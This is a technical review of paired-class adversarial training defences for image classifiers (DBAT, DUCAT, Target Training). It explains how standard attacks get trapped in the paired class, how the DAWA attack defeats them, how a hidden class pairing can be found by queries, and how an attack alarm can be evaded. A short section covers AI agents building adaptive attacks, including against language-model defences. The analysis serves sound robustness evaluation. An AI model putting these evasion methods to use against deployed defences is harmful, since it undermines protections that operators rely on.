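Paired-class training is therefore new in its supervision. A developer could train the same maxout network with ordinary labels and let training determine which piece handles which images. DBAT and DUCAT instead use the labels to assign one piece mainly to clean images and the other to altered ones.

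The table shows the difference in a single training step, using the altered cat from the DBAT example, with probabilities of 0.15 for "cat" and 0.25 for "altered cat". It compares the hard-label loss with a loss on the merged probability, $-\log(p_y + p_{y+C})$, which corresponds to the sum rule.

| Class | Push with DBAT's hard label | Push with a loss on the merged pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | down 0.15 | up 0.225 |
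| Altered cat | up 0.75 | up 0.375 |
| Dog | down 0.55 | down 0.55 |
| All others | down 0.05 | down 0.05 |

Both losses lower the wrong classes' scores equally, but the merged loss raises both scores of the true pair instead of only one. Even Lindqvist trained without the summing layer.

A network trained on merged scores would be a useful control because it would have the same number of parameters and the same mapping rule as DBAT. Any difference in accuracy would have to come from DBAT's separate labels for altered images. Neither Levi and Kontorovich nor Wang and colleagues report this comparison.

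### Using the adversarial half as an alarm

The mapping rule discards information about whether the winning score came from the natural or the adversarial half. Wang and colleagues treat a winning adversarial class as a sign of a possible attack, and the classifier then recovers the original class. If this sign were reliable, a paired-class network would also detect attacks.

If a win by an adversarial class is used as an alarm, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that trigger it, must be low. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and the alarm flags 90% of attacks and 2% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag 90 attacks and about 2,000 clean images, so only about 4% of its warnings would be real.

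Neither Wang and colleagues nor Levi and Kontorovich report a false-alarm rate. The rate can't be calculated from their clean accuracies, because a clean cat labeled "altered cat" counts as correct. DBAT's plots of clean and altered test images show little mixing, which suggests the rate is low. Counting the clean test images whose top class is in the second half would be enough to measure it. Grosse and colleagues reported the equivalent rate for their single outlier class as 0.5% on MNIST.

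DUCAT's labels make the alarm less clear-cut. On a clean image, the natural class ideally leads its partner by only about 1.10 in logits, so a modest error in the scores could set off the alarm. Wang and colleagues also deliberately avoid strictly separating clean and altered images, which weakens the case for using the winning half as evidence of an attack.

In the basic version of Target Training, both classes of a pair learn from the same unaltered images, so which of the two wins doesn't show whether an image has been attacked. Lindqvist lists probabilities for ten clean MNIST digits, and the added class won for two of them, the 1 (0.565) and the 9 (0.570). After the CW-$L_2$ attack, the natural class narrowly won for both. A detector that flagged an image whenever the added class won would have flagged the clean versions of these two digits and missed the altered ones.

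A graded alarm might work better than a simple check of which half won. For the predicted class $\hat{y}$, the adversarial share of the pair's probability is

$$\frac{p_{\hat{y}+C}}{p_{\hat{y}} + p_{\hat{y}+C}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_{\hat{y}} - z_{\hat{y}+C}}}$$

Under DUCAT's default labels, this share should be near 0.25 for clean images and near 1 for altered ones. A developer could, for example, raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more attacks.

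No threshold solves the problem of an attacker who wants to avoid detection, because the attacker can search for an altered cat that the network confidently assigns to the natural class "dog", with a much lower score for "altered dog". The final prediction is then wrong, and the input isn't flagged. Finding such an image is harder than causing just any error, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the single outlier class met a similar requirement every time on MNIST.

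## Attacks that know which classes are paired

Standard attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack count a move from "cat" to "altered cat" as a success, although both labels map back to "cat". They may therefore stop too early or search in the wrong direction, which makes the network look more robust than it is. A fair test needs a full-knowledge attack, which uses both the network's parameters and the mapping rule in its search.

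### An attack that stops too early

Suppose a network has three natural classes and the true class is 1. An attack has altered an image so that the network gives it these logits:

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural class | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial class | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The ordinary margin compares natural class 1 with the largest of the five other scores, which gives 2.0 − 2.6 = −0.6. A negative margin normally means the classifier is wrong, so the attack records a success and stops. But the pair margin, which compares the larger score in the true pair with the largest score outside it, is 2.6 − 1.2 = 1.4. The mapping rule turns adversarial class 1 back into class 1, so the final prediction is still right.

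Running the attack for longer may not help, because at these logits about 60% of PGD's upward push goes to adversarial class 1. Further steps can move the image deeper into that harmless class.

The attack may find an image that works and then discard it. Suppose the search also passes through an image with natural logits (2.2, 2.4, 0.5) and adversarial logits (2.3, 0.6, 0.3). Class 2 has the highest logit, so this image fools the classifier.

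| | Harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for natural class 1 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary margin | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pair margin | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Final prediction | class 1 (right) | class 2 (wrong) |

An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss, or with the lowest ordinary margin, would keep the harmless one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss like this inconsistent, because even an input that maximises it may not fool the classifier. They studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already run adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques. Their advice includes attacking the whole defence rather than just the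 network inside it, and choosing a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. For paired classes, this means including the mapping rule and using the pair margin or something close to it.

AutoAttack's default settings do neither. Its targeted attack, for example, compares the target's logit with that of the true natural class. In the first image above, raising natural class 2 from 1.0 to 2.1 would count as a success by that comparison, although adversarial class 1 would still lead with 2.6. On CIFAR-10, its nine targets also cover fewer than half of the 19 other outputs of a paired-class network, and one of the nine may be the true class's own partner. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns more generally that researchers have tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so even the best of them may fail against a new one.

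### Three attackers against DBAT

Levi and Kontorovich measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the mapping rule. They ran AutoAttack on DBAT, their hard-label method, under three assumptions about the attacker. In all three, the attacker has the network's parameters, but it either ignores the mapping rule, guesses it from a list of common functions, or knows it.

| Attacker's use of the mapping rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
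|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| Guesses it | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
| Knows it | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

Ignoring the rule overstates DBAT's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 and 16 on SVHN.

Levi and Kontorovich use the lowest figures as their main results, although they consider an attacker with constant access to the rule unrealistically powerful. They point out that a developer could publish a network without its mapping rule, or change the rule at any time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a stricter standard. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, and the attack must account for any later change to the defence. By that standard, only the 40.08% figure counts as DBAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

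Switching rules is also unlikely to give much protection, since most of the suggested rules amount to either the maximum or the sum. The margins under these two differ by at most 0.69, so an attacker who keeps searching until the pair margin falls below −0.69 fools both rules without needing to know which one the defender uses.

It is therefore surprising that DBAT's robust accuracy was almost 8 points higher when the attacker guessed the rule than when the attacker knew it. One possible reason is that AutoAttack can stop as soon as an image crosses the boundary under the guessed rule. The image may then be only just misclassified, and a slightly different rule can classify it correctly. Levi and Kontorovich don't specify which guesses led to the 47.82%, so this explanation is hard to check. If it is right, an attacker could close most of the gap by pushing images a little further past the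 boundary.

Levi and Kontorovich also tried attacks that ignore the rule and target the network's internal features or its full list of outputs. One of these, called a feature adversary, looks for a permitted change that gives an image nearly the same internal features as a picture from another class. DBAT kept between 84.5% and 86.8% accuracy under these attacks, which each ran for 500 iterations. These figures are weak evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack, which also ignores the rule, lowered accuracy to 50.31%. They conclude that an adaptive attacker benefits from including the mapping rule.

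### Whether the pairing can stay secret

For DUCAT, the method with two-hot labels, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the mapping rule, and so doesn't know which outputs belong together. The attacker does have the network's architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, and can see that it has $2C$ outputs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual definition of a white-box attack covers only the computation that an attacker differentiates, which excludes the mapping rule because it runs after the network has produced its scores. They also argue that the numbering of the adversarial classes is arbitrary, so an attacker cannot assume that class 14 is the partner of class 4. With ten natural classes, there are about 3.6 million possible pairings. They concede that an attacker could find the right one by querying the classifier repeatedly.

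This concession matters despite the number of possible pairings, because an attacker can identify the pairs one at a time. The attacker could alter a picture of a cat until the network's top output changes to an unknown class, then submit the picture to the deployed classifier. If the classifier still answers "cat", the unknown class is the partner of "cat". Ten such tests, with a few repeats, would be enough for CIFAR-10.

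An attacker who has DUCAT's parameters may not need any queries. The ideal gap between the paired logits is only about $\ln 3$, so "altered cat" should usually have the second-highest score on clean pictures of cats. Averaging the outputs over a few such pictures would probably reveal the pairing.

The pairing is also a poor secret because it is hard to change after it leaks. The network learns during training which output belongs to altered cats. Renumbering the outputs would not stop someone who already has the parameters, and mapping "altered cat" to another class would make the classifier mislabel altered cats. A defence that depends on hiding the pairing would therefore lose much of its value once a few simple tests had revealed the pairing.

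### The robustness reported for DUCAT

Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to four kinds of adversarial training and tested the results with AutoAttack, which did not use the mapping rule when searching for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DUCAT raised robust accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61% for PGD-AT, the standard method. The gain was 9.46 points for Consistency-AT, 3.48 for MART and 0.55 for TRADES. With PGD-AT on a larger network, WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 50.96% to 58.77%.

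These would be very large gains. Wang and colleagues list 18 other methods for easing the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, all without extra training data and nearly all on the same network. The best reaches 53.65% robust accuracy. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, where DUCAT raised PGD-AT from 25.02% to 25.20% and MART from 25.00% to 27.44%.

They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks at other perturbation budgets, although the training attack always used 8/255.

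| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 71.43% | 63.90% | 46.74% | 13.70% | 0.39% |
| PGD-AT with DUCAT | 74.70% | 68.93% | 58.61% | 28.00% | 6.74% |

DUCAT's lead grows from 3.3 points at the smallest budget to 14.3 at 16/255. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network has learned what distinguishes altered images in general, instead of memorizing alterations of one size. But one would also expect this pattern if the attack were getting stuck in the paired class. A larger budget makes it easier to fool an ordinary network, but it also makes it easier to push an image from "cat" into "altered cat", where an attack that ignores the pairing gains nothing by continuing.

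### Targeted attacks on DUCAT

Wang and colleagues considered that an attacker might try to avoid the paired class, so they tested ten-step PGD aimed toward a randomly chosen class instead of just away from the true one. To get a cat image classified as "dog", this attack has to lower the scores of both "cat" and "altered cat", so it is less likely to get stuck. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks with and without DUCAT.

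| Base method | Untargeted, without DUCAT | Untargeted, with DUCAT | Random natural target, without DUCAT | Random natural target, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.81% | 65.10% | 73.02% | 70.23% |
| Consistency-AT | 53.20% | 66.83% | 74.26% | 72.41% |
| MART | 53.61% | 58.42% | 70.48% | 73.87% |
| TRADES | 52.14% | 52.66% | 72.68% | 73.63% |

They conclude that targeted attacks are not a serious threat, because DUCAT is more accurate under them than under untargeted attacks. Average accuracy was nearly the same whether the targets were adversarial classes (72.45%) or natural ones (72.54%).

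Comparing the networks with and without DUCAT suggests the opposite conclusion, because most of the apparent improvement disappears when the attack targets a class outside the true pair. For PGD-AT and Consistency-AT, DUCAT's lead of more than 13 points under the untargeted attack becomes a deficit of 2 to 3 points under the targeted one. These are also the two methods for which DUCAT reported the largest gains under AutoAttack.

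The targeted attack looks weak in absolute terms because it gets only one random target per image. An altered cat image may be easy to turn into a dog but almost impossible to turn into a truck, and an attacker can choose the dog. A proper test would target each of the nine wrong natural classes in turn and count the image as robust only if every attempt failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this kind of scoring, which judges each image by the most damaging attack on it.

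### An attack on both classes of the true pair

In March 2026 Yunrui Yu and colleagues published such an adaptive attack in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. They describe the paired class as a "safe sink" that collects the images from conventional attacks. DAWA, their attack, lowers the scores of both classes in the true pair at the same time. It searches for an image that makes this loss as large as possible:

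$$\alpha\, L(\tilde{z}, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\tilde{z}, y+C)$$

Here $L(\tilde{z}, k)$ is the cross-entropy loss with $k$ as the correct class. The scores $\tilde{z}$ are the logits divided by the gap between the two largest. This rescaling avoids the rounding errors that can stall PGD on networks with very large logits.

The weight $\alpha$ decides which of the two scores gets more attention:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}}$$

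$\alpha$ is close to 1 when the natural class is well ahead of its partner and close to 0 when the partner is ahead, so the attack concentrates on whichever class is ahead. The constant $c$ sets how abruptly the attack shifts between them. DAWA recalculates $\alpha$ at every step but treats it as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

In the three-class example, where natural class 1 has a logit of 2.0 and its partner 2.6, setting $c = 2$ makes $\alpha$ about 0.23, so the attack gives the partner 77% of the weight. The table compares the resulting pushes on the scores with those from PGD on natural class 1. DAWA's pushes apply to the rescaled scores, so only their directions and proportions can be compared with PGD's.

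| Score | PGD on natural class 1 | DAWA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural class 1 | down 0.75 | almost unchanged |
| Adversarial class 1 | up 0.45 | down 0.14 |
| The four outputs of classes 2 and 3, together | up 0.30 | up 0.14 |

PGD mostly moves the image from one correct class to the other. DAWA lowers the higher of the true pair's two scores and raises the scores of the wrong classes, which is needed to change the final prediction.

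A simpler version of the attack would set $\alpha$ to exactly 1 or 0, lowering only the higher of the two scores. It might then waste steps alternating between them, lowering "cat" until "altered cat" leads, then lowering "altered cat" until "cat" leads again. Yu and colleagues tested values of $c$ from 0.1 to 100. Against PGD-AT with DUCAT, the attack was strongest when $c$ was about 2 and weaker at 100, which is close to a hard switch.

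DAWA also stops only when the pair margin is negative, so it doesn't count a move into the paired class as a success. It starts from a random point, takes large steps that shrink over time, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The basic version runs for 100 iterations. A longer version runs for 1,000 and adds targeted attacks, each of which raises the scores of a wrong natural class and its partner together.

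### DUCAT's robustness under DAWA

Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT with three of its four base methods, at the usual budget of 8/255. The table's last column shows the AutoAttack results Wang and colleagues reported for the same base methods without paired classes.

| Network | With DUCAT: AutoAttack | With DUCAT: DAWA, 100 iterations | With DUCAT: DAWA, 1,000 iterations | Without DUCAT: AutoAttack |
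|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PGD-AT | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| PGD-AT | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% | 25.02% |
| MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% | 25.00% |
| Consistency-AT | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% | 25.39% |

The longer attack roughly halves the robust accuracy of PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10. In all six cases, the network trained with DUCAT is then less robust than the one trained by the same method without it. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 17.2 points for PGD-AT, 6.9 for MART and 16.4 for Consistency-AT. PGD-AT with DUCAT, at 29.52%, also falls below all 18 methods in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the lowest of which has 33.35%.

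Results for other attacks support the explanation that the paired class traps them. Yu and colleagues ran DAWA, PGD and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss with the same number of iterations, step sizes and momentum. PGD-AT with DUCAT kept 32.01% accuracy under DAWA, 62.71% under PGD and 73.03% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner loss considers only the true class and its strongest rival. If that rival is the paired class, the attack pushes up only that class's score, while PGD also pushes up the scores of the wrong classes. DUCAT therefore appears more robust against attacks that favour the strongest rival more heavily.

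Against PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three iterations than AutoAttack did in 4,900. DAWA's first steps are large enough to cross the whole perturbation budget at once, but they would not have helped if the model had been truly robust within that budget. AutoAttack probably did worse because it was searching in the wrong direction, which thousands of extra steps do little to fix.

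MART loses less than the other two methods, perhaps because its stability penalty works against the separation that DUCAT's labels are meant to produce. A weaker separation would trap fewer attacks, which is consistent with MART's smaller reported gain from DUCAT.

A trap explains why AutoAttack overstated DUCAT's robustness, but not why the networks became less robust than before. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other defences. Developers often combine a new defence with adversarial training and expect each to strengthen the other, but many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, often because the training attack was too weak to find real adversarial examples. The same may have happened in DUCAT's last 25 epochs if PGD moved many images only into the paired class. Choosing each final network by its accuracy under ten-step PGD also favours networks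 in which the trap works well.

Like DUCAT, Lindqvist's Target Training lost most of its accuracy under PGD once the attack included the merging step.

### Inconsistencies and missing tests

The main results table in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* doesn't match a chart near the beginning of the paper, although both describe PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

| Attack | Results table | Chart |
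|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.71% | 60.64% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.03% | 71.72% |
| AutoAttack | 58.61% | 56.80% |
| DAWA, 100 iterations | 32.01% | 35.60% |
| DAWA, 1,000 iterations | 29.52% | 26.42% |

Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table's clean accuracy, PGD and AutoAttack results match, to two decimal places, the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published, so those columns probably come from the earlier paper. The chart may show a different network that Yu and colleagues trained or tested themselves. But a different network can't fully explain the difference, because the chart's network looks more robust than the table's under the short version of DAWA and less robust under the long one.

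The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the two sets of numbers differ. In both, the longer attack lowers accuracy by about 30 points and leaves the network far below the 46.74% that PGD-AT reaches without paired classes.

Yu and colleagues also don't report AutoAttack results with the mapping rule included, as Levi and Kontorovich did for DBAT. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from DAWA's two-part loss and how much any attack would achieve once it stopped counting the paired class as an error. They didn't run DAWA on the networks without DUCAT either, so the comparison with those networks mixes two attacks. AutoAttack is much more reliable on ordinary networks, though, because they have no paired classes that it could wrongly count as errors.

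They also left out TRADES with DUCAT. DUCAT improved TRADES only slightly under AutoAttack, so the paired classes may have trapped few attacks. If so, DAWA should lower its accuracy less than it did for PGD-AT.

DBAT is another important omission. A better attack could lower its 40.08% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The drop would probably be smaller than DUCAT's, because AutoAttack already had the mapping rule and so did not count the paired class as an error. However, an attack through the maximum rule works on only one score of the pair at a time, much like the hard switch that made DAWA weaker. The nearly equal result for the sum rule suggests that this weakens the attack only slightly on CIFAR-10, but DAWA's targeted version could still cause a larger drop.

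Neither a reply from DUCAT's developers nor an independent replication of the DAWA results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Automating adaptive attacks

DUCAT's AutoAttack results stood for more than a year before Yu and colleagues published an attack designed for DUCAT. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to understand each defence and adjust the attack to it. Later work has automated part of this process.

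*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a program that assembles an attack from reusable components and tunes it to a given defence. On 24 defences, it roughly matched or outperformed AutoAttack, and for ten of the networks it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. Whether such a program could handle paired classes depends on the losses and success tests it can choose from. If all of them counted "altered cat" as a wrong answer, more searching would not help.

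AI agents can in principle correct the success test themselves, because they can read how a defence works. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to write a program that produces adversarial examples against it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a training course. In the paper's first version, the best agent on the research code succeeded against 21% of the defences. The later conference version reports 37% for a combination of agents, and 87% on the simplified code. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

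*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to develop new attack algorithms against language models. The best of these beat existing methods, and the paper argues that automated search for attacks tailored to a defence should become the minimum standard for testing it. Paired classes would be a relatively easy case for such an agent, because the DBAT and DUCAT papers both state the mapping rule. An agent that understood the rule would mainly have to change the loss and the test for success.

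## Clean and robust accuracy in the experiments

Levi and Kontorovich wanted DBAT, the hard-label method, to provide useful robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, rather than to be as robust as possible. The table compares DBAT with normal training and with three methods that keep one label per class. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the attack on DBAT had access to the mapping rule.

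| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.43% | 0% | 79.30% | 0% | 96.85% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 85.10% | 51.52% | 56.73% | 24.12% | 89.90% | 45.25% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 58.24% | 24.90% | 90.35% | 49.50% |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% | 62.97% | 23.96% | 94.11% | 45.41% |
| DBAT | 95.01% | 40.08% | 75.18% | 18.17% | 96.86% | 40.49% |

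Among the four robust methods, DBAT has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its error rate on clean images is 4.99%, compared with 14.90% for adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is 11.44 percentage points lower.

Generalist is the hardest of the three for DBAT to beat. It trains one network on clean images and another on altered ones, and regularly combines their parameters into a third. On CIFAR-10 this recovers more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, without lowering robust accuracy. DBAT's clean accuracy is 3.98 points higher than Generalist's, but its robust accuracy is 12.83 points lower.

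### Differences between the networks compared

The results for normal and adversarial training are the same, to two decimal places, as those in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Levi, Attias and Kontorovich. Levi and Kontorovich probably reused them, which would make the comparison less even than it looks.

The difference in network size is largest on CIFAR-100, where the earlier paper used a PreAct ResNet-18 and DBAT used the much larger WRN-34-10. Size alone could explain a few points of accuracy. When Wang and colleagues moved ordinary adversarial training from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.56% to 59.95% and robust accuracy from 25.02% to 27.27%. On equal networks, DBAT's lead in clean accuracy might shrink from 18 points to about 15, and its deficit in robust accuracy might grow from 6 points to about 8.

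On CIFAR-10 the networks are the same, but DBAT was trained for up to 200 epochs with weight averaging and Cutout. The earlier paper used 100 epochs and mentions neither technique. Without them, DBAT's clean accuracy is about 92.8% and its robust accuracy is about 36.5%. Its lead over adversarial training in clean accuracy then falls to 7.7 points, and its deficit in robust accuracy grows to 15 points.

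The 2021 paper's method, DIAL, takes the opposite approach to separate labels. It adds a small second classifier that is trained to distinguish clean images from altered ones, and trains the rest of the network to make this impossible. One version reached 89.59% clean accuracy and 49.85% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Hiding the difference between clean and altered images can therefore also raise clean accuracy, while reducing robustness much less than DBAT does.

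Removing the second classifier from this version lowered clean accuracy by about 1.8 points, to roughly 87.8%. The remaining network is trained on both clean and altered images with their ordinary labels. This is close to the control that DBAT lacks, although the attack and the other training settings differ. The result suggests that adding clean images accounts for perhaps 3 points of DBAT's 10-point gain in clean accuracy.

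### The weight on altered images

Levi and Kontorovich varied $\lambda$, DBAT's weight on the altered copies, on CIFAR-10 and again gave AutoAttack the mapping rule.

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 (default) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.81% | 96.58% | 95.70% | 95.01% | 93.52% | 93.24% | 92.76% | 92.56% |
| Robust accuracy | 18.40% | 20.50% | 34.56% | 40.08% | 42.97% | 44.47% | 44.80% | 45.91% |

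Raising the weight improves robust accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy at first, but the trade-off worsens at higher weights. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 14 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Going from 1 to 8 adds less than 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5. Above 10, training began to diverge, which Levi and Kontorovich attribute to putting too much weight on classes whose images keep changing. Starting with a low weight and raising it gradually helped to some extent.

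DBAT doesn't reach the 51.52% of ordinary adversarial training anywhere in this range. When Levi and Kontorovich lowered the weight in TRADES to favour clean accuracy, it lost almost all its robustness before it could match DBAT on clean images, and with a weight below 0.1 it didn't learn a robust network. The two methods therefore cover different parts of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

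The reference value for normal training may also be too low. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest weight, DBAT is 1.38 points more accurate on clean images than the normally trained network. A few altered images may help, but longer training, weight averaging and Cutout are a more likely explanation. A normally trained network with all three might reach 96.81% or more. DBAT's default setting would then lower clean accuracy by at least 1.8 points, not 0.42. The same doubt applies to SVHN, where DBAT appears to lose no clean accuracy.

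### A random choice between two networks

A developer can get some robustness at high clean accuracy without any new training method, by keeping a normally trained network and a robust one and picking between them at random for each image. Suppose the robust network handles a share $q$ of the images. If $a_n$ and $a_r$ are the clean accuracies of the normal and the robust network, and $r$ is the accuracy of the robust one under attack, then the pair has

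$$\text{clean accuracy} = a_n - q\,(a_n - a_r), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = q\,r$$

This assumes that the normal network always fails under attack. It slightly underestimates the pair's robust accuracy, because an attacker who doesn't know which network will answer has to fool both with the same image.

DBAT reaches 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The normal network's clean accuracy is 0.42 points higher than DBAT's and 10.33 points higher than the adversarially trained network's. A pair that divides the images between these two networks can therefore match DBAT's clean accuracy if it sends at most about 4% of them to the adversarially trained network, which leaves the pair with about 2% robust accuracy. The table also includes two stronger pairs.

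| Classifier with 95.01% clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice: normal (95.43%) or adversarial training | 2.1% |
| Random choice: normal (95.43%) or Generalist | 5.1% |
| Random choice: hypothetical normal network (96.81%) or Generalist | 16.5% |
| DBAT | 40.1% |

DBAT is far above all three, so it does more than trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. It would still be ahead even if a stronger attack halved its robust accuracy, as happened to DUCAT.

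Higher values of $\lambda$ do worse in the same test. Choosing at random between default DBAT and Generalist would give 92.56% clean accuracy, the same as DBAT with $\lambda = 8$, and about 48% robust accuracy, compared with 45.91% for DBAT with $\lambda = 8$. A developer who wants more robustness than the default offers would do better to mix in a different network than to raise $\lambda$.

DUCAT, the method with two-hot labels, only narrowly beats a random choice between a normally trained ResNet-18 and an ordinary adversarially trained one. If the normally trained network reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the random choice gives about 24% robust accuracy at DUCAT's clean accuracy of 88.81%. DUCAT kept 29.52% when *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* re-evaluated it. Some methods with one label per class have much higher robust accuracy at a similar clean accuracy. Wang and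 colleagues' own comparison includes one, VFD, which guides a robust ResNet-18 with the features of an accurate network. It reached 88.30% clean accuracy and 46.60% under AutoAttack.

### Summary scores

Several papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one number, and the ranking depends heavily on how they do it. Levi and Kontorovich use F1-robust, which comes from *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*. It adapts the F1 score, a standard way to balance two kinds of error:

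$$F_1\text{-robust} = \frac{R}{R + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_{\text{adv}} + E_{\text{clean}})}$$

Here $R$ is the number of altered images the network classifies correctly, $E_{\text{adv}}$ is the number of altered images it gets wrong, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean images it gets wrong. With equal numbers of clean and altered images, the formula simplifies to $2r/(2 + r - a)$, where $a$ is clean accuracy and $r$ is robust accuracy, both as fractions.

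The 2021 paper measured $r$ with 20-step PGD, and the later DBAT paper evidently did the same. The DBAT paper's score of 0.659 for TRADES exactly matches the value computed from TRADES's accuracy under that attack, and DBAT's accuracy of 58.10% gives 0.712, close to the published 0.710. But 20-step PGD greatly overstates DBAT's robustness, so the table recalculates the score with the AutoAttack results. It also includes the harmonic mean, $2ar/(a+r)$, which Wang and colleagues call the Natural-Robustness Ratio.

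| Method on CIFAR-10 | F1-robust, published | F1-robust with AutoAttack | Harmonic mean with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAT | 0.710 | 0.553 | 0.564 |
| Generalist | 0.685 | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| TRADES | 0.659 | 0.631 | 0.653 |
| Adversarial training | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.642 |

DBAT drops from first place to last because of the change of attack, not the change of formula, since both formulas give nearly the same results once $r$ comes from AutoAttack. Raising $\lambda$ to 8 lifts DBAT's harmonic mean to 0.614, still below that of adversarial training.

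DUCAT's scores fall even further. Wang and colleagues reported a harmonic mean of 0.706 for adversarial training with DUCAT and 0.598 without it. Using the re-evaluated robust accuracy lowers DUCAT's score to 0.443.

Neither formula has a deeper justification, though. A harmonic mean punishes whichever accuracy is lower, and under attack that is always robust accuracy. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier would care more about how often attacks happen. If a share $\rho$ of all inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is

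$$(1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,r$$

By this measure, DBAT beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when fewer than about 46% of inputs are attacks, and it beats Generalist when fewer than about 24% are. It beats the normally trained network when more than about 1% of inputs are attacks, or more than about 4% if normal training can reach 96.81% clean accuracy. DBAT would therefore be the best of the four for a classifier that faces occasional attacks, from about 1% or 4% of inputs up to about 24%.

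The calculation counts every mistake equally. But a successful attack often does more harm than an ordinary error, and an attacker can try many images and use only those that work. Both facts favour the more robust networks. If one successful attack did as much harm as ten ordinary mistakes, DBAT's advantage over Generalist would end once about 3% of inputs were attacks.

### Corruptions, other norms and transferred attacks

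Levi and Kontorovich also found that DBAT did better than adversarial training in many other settings. The corruption test applies 18 kinds of ordinary damage to the CIFAR-10 test images, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks limit the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any single colour value. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the altered images on a different network.

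| Test on CIFAR-10 | DBAT | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.01% | 85.10% | +9.91 |
| Natural corruptions, average | 87.55% | 76.78% | +10.77 |
| $L_1$ PGD, budget 12, 100 steps | 77.74% | 59.94% | +17.80 |
| $L_2$ PGD, budget 0.5, 100 steps | 76.45% | 63.77% | +12.68 |
| $L_\infty$ DeepFool | 81.65% | 67.29% | +14.36 |
| $L_\infty$ Carlini–Wagner, budget 8/255 | 55.38% | 54.03% | +1.35 |
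| PGD transferred from a normal network | 87.00% | 84.22% | +2.78 |
| PGD transferred from a separate copy | 69.25% | 67.70% | +1.55 |
| AutoAttack | 40.08% | 51.52% | −11.44 |

DBAT's 10.77-point lead on corrupted images comes mostly from its higher clean accuracy. Corruption lowers accuracy by 7.5 points on average for DBAT and 8.3 for adversarial training, so better resistance to corruption accounts for less than one point of the lead.

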